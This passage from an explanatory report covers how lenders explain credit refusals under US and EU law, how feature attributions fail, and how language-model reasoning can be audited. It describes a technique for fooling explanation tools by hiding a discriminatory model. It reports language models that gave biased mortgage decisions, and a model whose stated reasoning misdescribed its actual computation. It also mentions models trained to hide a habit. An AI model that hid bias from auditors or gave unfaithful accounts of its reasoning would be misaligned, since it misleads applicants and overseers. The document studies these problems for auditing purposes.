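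Correlation between inputs can also hide a principal reason. If the bank replaced utilisation with three similar measures, such as this month's figure, last month's and the quarterly average, and gave each a third of the weight, each would contribute about −13 compared with all applicants. History at −30 and enquiries at −20 would then rank first, and a letter with two reasons would omit the card balance, even though the three measures together still lower the applicant's score by 40 points. The bank should therefore add up the contributions of closely related inputs before ranking them. No rule specifies which inputs belong together, and a bank could change the first reason by grouping them differently.

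#### Disagreement between methods

LIME can rank the reasons differently from SHAP even when neither makes a mistake. If the formula that LIME fits uses the original units, it recovers the bank's weights. Enquiries then look most important because they have the largest weight, at ten points each. With SHAP, the first reason was utilisation or history, depending on the baseline. All three answers describe the same formula correctly, but LIME's weights show how much one more unit would change the score, not how much each factor contributed to the applicant's 80-point shortfall. If the bank recorded history in months instead of years, the weight for history would fall from 5 to about 0.4, even though the applicant's history was the same.

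Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues studied such conflicts in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data that included German credit records, and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most and in what order. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered this problem at work but had no principled way to resolve it, and tended to rely on rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

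Regulation B allows several methods, so a lender doesn't have to prove that they all agree. But a method's results must be substantially similar to those of one of the two methods suggested in the commentary. In a nonlinear model, those two methods can be interpreted in more than one way, so it isn't clear what the results should be compared with. The most a careful lender can do is choose a method and baseline in advance, record why, and use them for every applicant.

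#### Deliberate manipulation

An honest lender may choose a method badly, but a dishonest one can design a model to deceive it. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited the unrealistic cases that both methods use to test a model. For the loan, the attack would work like this:

1. The lender builds a discriminatory model that decides by ethnicity.
2. It builds a harmless model that decides by, say, income.
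3. It trains a detector to tell real applications from the artificial ones that an explanation method generates.
4. The combined system sends real applications to the discriminatory model and artificial ones to the harmless model.

The explanation then mostly describes the harmless model. Slack and colleagues tested this on German credit data and other datasets, using a model that classified the credit applicants by gender. The explanations often ranked the harmless feature as most important. LIME was easier to fool than this version of SHAP.

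A cryptographic proof that the bank ran LIME correctly would not expose this attack, because the bank did run LIME on the committed model. An auditor would be more likely to detect it by inspecting the code, or by changing only the gender in real applications and comparing the decisions.

A lender can also manipulate the baseline without altering the model. Gabriel Laberge and colleagues showed in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) that a company could choose baseline cases that shrink the apparent effect of a sensitive feature but still look random to statistical tests. An auditor should therefore draw the baseline sample independently, or check that the lender fixed it beforehand.

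#### What an attribution can't predict

The CFPB said in its 2022 circular that the notice is meant to discourage discrimination and educate consumers, who can then improve their credit or correct a mistake. Unless the model is very simple, a contribution of −40 for utilisation doesn't show how much a consumer would gain by paying off some of the balance.

A second model could be the same as the bank's formula except that it deducts 40 points for utilisation below 60 percent and 80 points at 60 percent or above. In both models, the applicant's 80 percent utilisation lowers the score by 40 points compared with 40 percent utilisation. If the applicant reduces utilisation to 65 percent, the score rises by 15 points under the bank's formula but does not change under the second model. At 55 percent, it rises by 25 points under the bank's formula and 40 under the second model.

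Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their results cover methods that, like SHAP, produce contributions that sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and that add together when models are added together. For sufficiently flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at telling whether a small change to an input would raise or lower the output. Changing the input and running the model again can answer that question.

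This is a worst-case result, and lenders can avoid some of the worst cases. They often constrain a model so that, for example, higher utilisation never improves a score. The applicant then at least knows that paying off the card won't lower the score. The theorem undermines the idea that a SHAP-based letter will reliably show people how to qualify, but it doesn't make such a letter unlawful, because Regulation B doesn't require the bank to say what would change the decision.

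#### Translating inputs into reasons

Lenders usually attach a reason code, a short standard phrase, to each input. The CFPB provides a sample notice with a checklist of reasons, including incomplete applications and insufficient credit references. "Limited credit experience" describes two years of history quite well, and the form has a line for recent enquiries but none for card utilisation. The closest is "excessive obligations in relation to income", but someone who owes $400 on a card with a $500 limit has utilisation of 80 percent and may owe very little compared with their income.

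The bank should therefore write something like "high balance relative to card limit" in the blank space for other reasons. This is easy for a model with four inputs, but one with 800 might use the average time between transactions or a number that another neural network calculated from a bank statement. If nobody can say in plain language what such a number represents, even a perfect attribution won't give the lender a reason it can put in a letter.

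The stated reason can also be too broad. The CFPB pointed out in 2023 that, under Regulation B, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A lender that uses one code for 30 different inputs may calculate each input's contribution correctly and still leave out the detail the applicant needs.

These problems make the lender's argument incomplete. Attributions can supply the reasons if the lender has tested them against the model, chosen a defensible baseline, grouped related inputs sensibly and described them accurately, none of which a SHAP calculation does by itself.

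### How well the tools work in lending

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, examined lenders' tools with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. Their *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022) compared products from seven companies and several open-source methods on credit models of varying complexity. In one test, the team changed the features that a tool had identified and measured the effect on the predictions, to check whether those features drove them.

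Some tools identified important features reliably, even in complex models. No tool was best on every test, and results depended on how people set the tools up, so lenders that validate their explanations have better grounds for relying on them than lenders that install a package and trust its output. The tests measured agreement with the model, so a tool could do well and still produce reasons that applicants don't understand.

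*Interpretable Machine Learning for Imbalanced Credit Scoring Datasets* (Yujia Chen, Raffaella Calabrese and Belén Martín-Barragán, 2024) found that LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable as defaults became rarer in the data. Lenders commonly work with such data because most borrowers repay.

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), Luyun Lin and Yiqing Wang retrained a credit-card default model repeatedly and compared the rankings of its features. The most and least important features changed rank less than those in between. If the same holds for individual applicants, a bank can be more confident about the first reason in its letter than the fourth. It could check this for the refused loan by retraining its model 100 times and counting how often each reason appears on the list.

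### Would a simpler model avoid the problem?

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that institutions should use interpretable models, which people can understand directly. She reasons that an explanation that always matched a black-box model would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. A lender using an interpretable model can read the reasons from the calculation that produced the decision.

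In a 2018 competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, Rudin and colleagues at Duke University entered a simple model that combined groups of related facts into subscores and then added these up. It was about as accurate as the black boxes they tried on the same data, which covered roughly 10,000 applications for home equity credit. This is only limited evidence against the usual objection that simple models make worse predictions, because the data had just 23 features, which experts had already designed to be informative. A complex model has less to discover in such data than in raw bank transactions.

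Broader comparisons show a modest advantage for complex models. In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight credit data sets, and several methods that combine many models beat logistic regression, the industry's traditional choice. But in *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2021), Björn Rafn Gunnarsson and colleagues found that deep neural networks did no better than shallower ones, and that boosted decision trees were the better choice.

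Even a one-percentage-point gain in accuracy means 1,000 more correct decisions in every 100,000. But a lender can often get much of the gain without a black-box model. Elena Dumitrescu and colleagues (2022) added simple rules from short decision trees to a logistic regression, and the result performed about as well as a random forest, a method that averages many trees. A clerk can still read such a rule, which might make an extra deduction from the score when an applicant has both high credit utilisation and a short credit history.

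In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Blattner, Spiess and Scott Nelson show that limiting lenders to fully transparent models can be inefficient when the best predictor is complex and the lender's aims don't differ too much from the regulator's. They favour audits aimed at the harm that concerns the regulator instead. Their case is strongest for a supervisor looking for discrimination across a whole portfolio. An applicant who has only a refusal letter can't carry out an audit, and has more to gain from a model whose reasons can be read directly rather than estimated.

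Rudin's position seems right for ordinary consumer loans with a few dozen well-understood inputs, because the likely loss of accuracy is small and the bank has a legal duty to give true reasons. Her position is weaker for people without a credit file, if a complex model of their bank transactions would approve many whom a scorecard would have to refuse.

A simple, interpretable model removes the approximation and most of the scope for hidden manipulation, but the bank must still choose whom to compare the applicant with and how to describe the result. The loan formula is about as interpretable as a model can be, and it still produced two different first reasons.

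### When a language model makes the decision

A bank could also give a language model the application, the credit file and some bank statements and ask it whether to lend. Regulation B would still apply, but the commentary's methods for identifying the reasons for a scoring system's refusal would not fit, because the model assigns no points and has no fixed list of factors.

The regulation divides lending systems into credit scoring systems, which lenders must derive from data and validate statistically, and "judgmental" systems, which include everything else. A general-purpose language model that nobody has validated on the bank's borrowers would probably count as judgmental. The commentary requires the reasons for a judgmental refusal to relate to factors that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. When the model makes the decision, there is no such person, but the sensible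 reading is that the bank must identify what the model relied on, since the reasons must be accurate under either kind of system.

The bank could try to measure this by changing the facts in the application and running the model again. With four facts, each either real or replaced by a baseline value, there are 16 versions to test, and the Shapley formula works as before. With 20 facts there are over a million versions, so the bank would have to test a sample of them. It would also need to run each version more than once if the model's answers to the same version vary.

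This method tests only the facts on the bank's list. If a spelling mistake or the applicant's neighbourhood affected the model's output, that influence would be present in every version and the attribution wouldn't reveal it. Methods that score individual words can detect other influences, but a bank couldn't give an applicant a contribution of −3 for the word "since" as a reason for refusal.

An experiment with mortgage applications shows that unlisted factors can strongly influence a model's decision. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang gave language models real loan data and varied the applicant's stated race. With one leading model, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Telling the model to avoid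 bias largely removed the approval gap. Newer models may behave differently, but a bank would need to run the same kind of test to know.

If a model's credit decisions depend on race as well as credit score, a refusal letter that gives only "credit score" as the reason is incomplete, because a white applicant with the same score might have got the loan. Adding race would make the letter more accurate, but the lender would be admitting that the refusal was unlawful.

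A safer design uses the language model only to read documents and a conventional scorecard to make the decision. For example, the model extracts an income of $40,000 from the payslips, the scorecard produces a score of 540, and the bank takes its reasons for refusal from the scorecard. But if the model misreads a card statement, the refusal letter will accurately state a reason that is based on a wrong figure.

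## The right to an explanation in European law

EU law gives a loan applicant two rights to an explanation, one in the GDPR and one in the AI Act. Both are more general than the American rule on principal reasons, which has no EU equivalent. Which right covers the refused loan depends mainly on how much a human was involved in the decision.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a controller what personal data it holds about them. If the controller makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for them. When a controller obtains the data, Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same kind of information without being asked, usually in a privacy notice.

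Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus left this article unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | The controller | The deployer |
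| What triggers it | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and a request | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III (except critical infrastructure), with the same kind of effects |
| What it covers | The logic, significance and envisaged consequences of the processing | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
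| Which technology | Any automated processing of personal data | AI only |
| Time limit | Normally one month | None stated |
| Where to complain | Data protection authority | Market surveillance authority |

Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be automated, so it covers a decision made by a loan officer who has read the score. But the applicant must consider the decision's effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant who suspects that the points for credit history disadvantage recent immigrants could cite the right to non-discrimination.

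Under Article 86(3), this right applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere. If the bank automatically refuses everyone who scores below 620, the GDPR entitles the applicant to an explanation, and Article 86 adds at most what the GDPR leaves out. If an officer weighs the score against other evidence, the GDPR right may not apply, in which case the applicant can rely on Article 86.

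The gap is harder to fill if a credit agency runs the system and sends the bank only the number 540. Article 86 covers a decision "taken by the deployer", but the agency doesn't decide on the loan, and the bank could deny that it uses the system under its own authority. In the test case the bank runs the software itself, so it is clearly the deployer.

A third law may make Article 86 largely redundant in consumer lending. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. A bank could reasonably argue that the directive already provides for the right in Article 86. The article would then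 matter more for decisions about jobs, university places and public benefits.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. The article is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another company's staff decide.

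The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on such a case in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as the court's first interpretation of the article. Lawyers usually call the case "SCHUFA", after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

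The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On that basis, the CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the score played "a determining role" in the granting of credit. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could decline to explain the score by saying that it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know the formula.

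The CJEU also ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. Anyone who calculates a score that determines a decision therefore needs one of three justifications: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

The SCHUFA judgment doesn't specify a percentage for "almost all". Its finding concerned people with low scores, so the relevant figure is the share of those people who are refused. A bank could easily measure how often its loan officers agree with the system instead. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants reach the pass mark and get a loan, and officers also approve 40 of the 100 who fall short. The officers agree with the system in 96 percent of cases, but they refuse only 60 percent of applicants with low scores, which is probably too few to count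 as "almost all".

It is less clear whether the ruling covers a bank that calculates its own score and has an officer sign each refusal. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on a pending case about expert evidence, applies the SCHUFA reasoning to human sign-off and concludes that a signature proves very little. A bank could reply that the CJEU was closing a gap that arises when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision, and that no such gap exists when one company does both. The commentary's view seems better when the officer refuses practically everyone who scores below 620, because if a signature were enough, any lender could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to sign.

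Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a new version in a package meant, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), to cut companies' compliance costs. The new version would replace the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. That would make fully automated refusals easier to defend, but would not by itself remove the right to an explanation.

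The Commission also wanted to let controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data. A refused applicant's request should still qualify, because contesting an automated decision is itself a right under the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the package on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing wording still applies.

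### What the bank has to explain

For years, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In Nannini's account, Selbst and Powles, and Goodman and Flaxman, thought it did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, and Brkan and Bonnet, thought it gave only a narrower right to learn that an automated system exists and how it works in general. They pointed out that the words "an explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, which isn't binding.

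The CJEU largely settled the dispute in favour of a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

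An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's account.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. It based this mainly on the right to contest an automated decision, which people can't use fully without understanding the reasons. The judgment sets out several requirements:

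- The controller must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied.
- The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used.
- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the controller from explaining it.

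The judgment also suggests a format for the explanation, since it says the Vienna court could find it sufficiently clear to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. For the refused loan, such an explanation would read as follows, with one fact changed at a time.

| Fact | Recorded value | Value that would have led to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 80 percent | 0 percent |
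| Income | 40 thousand | 120 thousand |
| Credit history | 2 years | 18 years |
| Recent enquiries | 3 | None, since even zero enquiries would give only 570 |

This is a counterfactual explanation. It compares the applicant's score with the pass mark instead of with other people, so it avoids the American problem of choosing a baseline. The last row is worth keeping even though changing that fact alone would not have helped. A letter that gave only the first row would leave the applicant unaware that the bank had counted enquiries, so it might fail the requirement about which data the bank used.

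The CJEU said only that the national court "could" accept this format, so other formats may also be lawful. A feature attribution that gives −40 points for card utilisation might be accepted if the bank explained the comparison in plain words in its letter. The bank's formula is simple enough for many people to follow, but the bank would be unwise to send it without the recorded inputs and an example.

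The words "actually applied" matter when a bank uses an explanation tool. If LIME's simple formula fits the bank's model badly around this applicant, the letter describes a procedure the bank didn't use. The bank also needs a record of which version of the model produced the score. In CK's case, the CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference the Vienna court confirmed between the result the company had reported to her and the one behind the refusal.

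The recorded data fall under a separate part of Article 15, which entitles people to see their personal data and check whether they are correct. The applicant can therefore obtain the 80 percent figure, notice that the card company never reported the final payment, and ask for a correction. An American refusal letter can leave out the 80 percent figure. The right of access also covers data the controller generates, such as the score of 540.

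### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it couldn't say more without revealing a trade secret. Austrian law supported it by excluding access, as a rule, where disclosure would endanger a company's secrets. The CJEU held that a member state may not decide in advance how secrecy and access are to be balanced. A controller that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see.

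The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the Vienna expert wanted. A judge could use that list to check whether the agency had applied the same rule to everyone, even if CK never saw the list. This resembles the "qualified transparency" that Nannini says Kaminski described in 2019. Under this approach, individuals receive meaningful information, and regulators and experts get deeper access.

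Even a short explanation can reveal the secret weights behind a score. Suppose the applicant learns the score and the pass mark along with the table above. The score was 80 points too low. Utilisation 80 percentage points lower, income 80 thousand higher or 16 more years of history would each have closed the gap. Each percentage point of utilisation therefore lowers the score by one point, each thousand of income raises it by one, and each year of history raises it by five. The applicant now knows three of the four weights. If the software company objects, the authority could let the bank give ranges or leave out the exact score, though either would make the explanation harder to check.

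A bank that bought its system may not know the formula it has to explain. The CJEU rejected complexity as an excuse, and a vendor's secrecy seems no better an excuse, since the bank chose the vendor. Selbst and Powles had suggested that companies can't lawfully use a system nobody can explain. The judgment doesn't go that far, but a bank that can't explain its refusals breaks the law each time an applicant asks for the reasons.

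### Has Article 86 started to apply?

The AI Act's requirements for logging and technical documentation won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. One can nevertheless argue from the Act's text that applicants already have a right to an explanation under Article 86:

1. Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, except where that article sets another date.
2. For high-risk systems, the postponed dates cover only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3.
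3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX.
4. None of the other exceptions in Article 113 covers it.
5. Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

Mahale accepts this conclusion but objects to its effect. A bank must already explain its decisions, even though the records that could support the explanations are not yet compulsory.

The drafting offers some further support. For AI in regulated products, the original Article 113 postponed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", whichever chapter they were in. The Omnibus replaced that phrase with a list of sections. The legislature could have kept the broader wording if it had wanted to postpone related rights in other chapters.

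The main objection concerns the meaning of "high-risk":

1. Article 86 covers only decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III".
2. Article 6(2) is the provision that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk.
3. Article 6(2) is in Chapter III, Section 1, which doesn't apply to these systems until 2 December 2027.
4. Until then, no system is legally high-risk, and Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

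The objection isn't conclusive, because the Act sometimes uses the term "high-risk AI systems" for systems that were on the market before the classification rules apply, as in Article 111(2). The term in Article 86 could likewise mean the uses listed in Annex III. Without Article 6, it would be unclear which listed systems can leave the high-risk class, but credit scoring can't leave it in any case.

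But Article 111(2) creates a more serious problem for the applicant, because its exemption for older systems covers deployers such as the bank as well as providers. The exemption does not apply to the Act's prohibitions, but it does apply to Article 86. If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, every scoring system that a bank uses before then counts as an older system. The bank would owe no explanation under Article 86 today, and might never owe one for a system that stays the same.

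An applicant could answer that Article 111(2) is meant to spare companies from redesigning old systems, and that a letter explaining a refusal requires no redesign. That is a fair reading of its purpose, but its text refers to the whole Regulation. The argument from Article 113 is therefore sound about Article 86 in general, but unlikely to help someone whom a private bank refuses credit in December 2026. Such an applicant should rely on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

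Summaries of the Omnibus don't settle whether the postponement covers Article 86. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the privacy think tank FPF, describes the postponement as covering the obligations for high-risk systems, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* refers to the "high-risk rules under Annex III". Either phrase could include Article 86. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the change as limited to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which fits Mahale's reading better.

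The Sofia District Court has asked the CJEU about Article 86 in two disputes, neither of which concerns credit. In the first, a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills that it had calculated automatically (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a court can demand the source code and algorithm. Phone bills aren't among the uses in Annex III, so Article 86 probably wouldn't cover them even after December 2027. The CJEU rejected a later request in a case between the same parties as manifestly inadmissible because the request didn't contain enough information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

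In the other dispute, between two insurers, the evidence includes an expert's report written with the help of software. The Sofia court asks whether Article 86 requires the expert to give a full account of the algorithm, and whether the Act can affect legal relationships that began before it applied. EU Law Radar observes that a duty to disclose everything would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, while a lighter duty might let the software licence determine how much anyone can explain. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests a middle course, in which the person receives a plain explanation and the judge receives the confidential details.

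In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May that neither case could succeed under Article 86, "at least not yet". The Sofia court sent both requests before the Omnibus existed, so neither addresses whether the postponement covers Article 86.

### Showing the system's role in a decision

Once Article 86 applies, a bank whose officer signed the refusal will have to explain the system's role in the decision, which a feature attribution can't show. Suppose two officers receive the same file with a score of 540. One refuses everybody below 620 without opening the file. The other reads it, learns that the applicant's job ends next month, and would have refused at any score. The score decided only the first case, but SHAP gives the same result for both, with card utilisation lowering the score by 40 points compared with the average applicant.

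The bank might say only that the software calculates a score and that an officer sees it and may depart from it. That description fits the words "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and may well be enough. But if the bank adds that the score was merely advisory, it is making a claim about how much the score influenced the decision. The SCHUFA test also depends on that influence, so the bank needs evidence of how far its officers rely on the score.

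Let R₁ be the officer's decision after seeing the score, and R₀ the decision the same officer would have made on the same file without it. Each equals 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The score caused the refusal if R₁ = 1 and R₀ = 0. The bank observes only R₁, which is an instance of what the statistician Paul Holland in 1986 called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Reusing an agent's random draws, as Mahale does, partly gets around the problem for software, but no one can make a loan officer decide the same file again as if they had never seen the score.

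#### Override rates

Most banks could easily count how often officers approve applicants whom the system would refuse. This count would help in deciding whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, because it is close to the evidence in SCHUFA, where the German court's finding concerned how often low scores led to refusals.

The override rate is much weaker evidence of why officers agree with the system. Suppose officers at two banks override four of every 100 low scores. At one bank, they approve the four applicants who complain loudest and confirm the other 96 refusals without review. At the other, they study every file and usually reach the same answer as the system because the score is accurate. Both banks have an override rate of 4 percent, but the score determines nearly every refusal at the first and hardly any at the second.

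#### Withholding the score at random

An experiment can distinguish these two banks. The bank calculates every score but hides it from the officer in a random half of cases. Suppose officers refuse 90 percent of applicants scoring below 620 when they see the score and 60 percent when they don't. Apart from chance variation, seeing the score raises the refusal rate for these applicants by 30 percentage points.

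The result also limits how many individual refusals the score could have caused. Suppose officers would refuse 90 of 100 low-scoring applicants if they saw the score and 60 of the same 100 if they didn't. At most 60 people could be refused under both conditions, and at least 50 must be, because 90 + 60 − 100 = 50. So between 30 and 40 of the 90 refusals, or 33 to 44 percent, happened only because the officer saw the score. If a low score never makes an officer more lenient, the number is exactly 30.

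But the experiment can't show whether this applicant is one of the 30. A court that decided only on what was more likely than not would find for the bank in all 90 cases and be wrong in at least 30. More data would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't identify the people. Further details about the applicant might narrow the range, but officers' decisions on similar files still vary.

The experiment also has a practical drawback, since lenders are legally required to assess creditworthiness and may depend on the score to do it. It would be safer to have a second officer decide each file without the score, with no effect on the applicant. But if the second officer approves a loan that the first refused, the score may not be the reason, because officers sometimes disagree even without any software.

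#### Decisions before and after seeing the score

To better judge the score's effect in a single case, the bank can make the officer record a provisional decision before seeing the score. If the officer changes the entry from "approve" to "refuse" a few seconds after seeing a score of 540, the applicant has strong evidence that the score changed the decision.

Officers can also record estimates, which show partial influence. Psychologists who study advice use this measure:

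weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer first puts the risk of default at 10 percent, the system estimates 30 percent, and the officer settles on 25 percent, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. If the first estimate already matches the advice, the measure is undefined, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether the officer would have followed the advice.

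The provisional decision isn't quite R₀, though. An officer who knows that a score is coming may read the file less carefully than one who has to decide alone. The officer may also change the decision for a reason other than the score, such as noticing an unpaid bill on a second reading. Recording a decision first can also alter the behaviour the bank wants to measure, since it may reduce over-reliance, as the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues suggests. That is a good reason to adopt the practice, but the records would then describe the new procedure and provide little evidence about refusals made under the old one.

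If the record has "refuse" both before and after, the score probably didn't change the outcome. It may still have mattered, for instance by stopping an officer with doubts from asking the applicant for a newer card statement.

#### Records of what the officer looked at

The bank's software can also log which documents the officer opened and for how long. These records are stronger evidence against the bank than for it. If the officer refused the loan six seconds after the score appeared and never opened the file, the bank can't credibly claim that a person weighed the evidence. A log showing the file open for 20 minutes would establish that the officer had time for an independent judgement, but the officer may have spent that time looking for reasons to support the score of 540.

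## Interpretability findings and model-written reasons as evidence

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large language model that reads the applicant's bank statements and recommends refusing the loan. Anyone who has the model's weights can inspect everything it computes, unlike a loan officer's private thoughts. The model also writes reasons, either while it works through the case or when asked afterwards. A bank that rents the model from another company usually has only these written reasons, because it doesn't have the weights.

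### Looking inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. The components in each layer take in numbers, called activations, from earlier layers and pass new ones on. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm the components carry out. They call a small part of the network a circuit if they believe it produces a particular behaviour.

One way to find a circuit is activation patching, which Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe in general terms. For the loan, it could work like this:

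1. Run the model on two versions of the file that differ only in the card balance, and measure how far it leans towards approval. Say the result is +2 with a paid-off card and −3 with utilisation of 80 percent.
2. Run the second version again, but give one component the activation it had in the first run.
3. Measure the change. If the result rises from −3 to +1, this component restores four of the five points. If it rises only to −2.9, the component matters little.
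4. Repeat this for the other components and keep those with large effects.
5. Remove each of these in turn to check that the circuit needs it.

A single component often responds to several unrelated things, so we can know that it matters without knowing what it represents. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. Suppose an activation is (4, 5), the pattern for overdue payments is (1, 2) and the pattern for rent is (2, 1). The activation equals 2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (2, 1), or two units of "overdue payments" and one of "rent". Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the autoencoder has to learn the patterns itself. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature can appear to represent a concept but stay inactive in some cases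 where the concept is present. A bank that looked only for an active "religion" feature could therefore miss some cases where religion was present.

To draw an attribution graph, researchers replace parts of the model with a substitute built from such features. They run it on one prompt, trace which features contributed to which others and to the answer, and test the main connections by changing features in the original model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts two of the results. The model added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table for "about 36 plus about 60", but said it had added the digits and carried the one. Given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, it wrote a derivation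 ending in 4, although it had worked backwards from the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that such inventions are visible in the graph but not in the text.

However, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The version of the method they used also takes as given which earlier words the model attended to, so it could not explain why the model focused on one transaction in a bank statement and not another.

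Newer tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether two such tools, or a sparse autoencoder, helped an AI investigator predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed a computer function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two of the function's parameters. None of the tools made the investigator's predictions better than reading the conversation alone. One tool's descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but identified the detail as the cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Similar tools had done better on models that researchers had trained to hide an unusual habit, probably because a planted habit stands out more than an ordinary cause.

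### Would two analysts find the same explanation?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this function in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. In a broader test, widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000.

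These two rules always give the same answer, so even if the bank picks the wrong one, it can still correctly tell an applicant what to change. Méloux and colleagues likewise discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. But researchers can test a language model on only a sample of inputs, and two circuits that agree on the sample may disagree about the next applicant.

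Lan and colleagues describe a larger disagreement, in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications and failed results, and guidelines such as testing a method on a scrambled network, where it should stop working.

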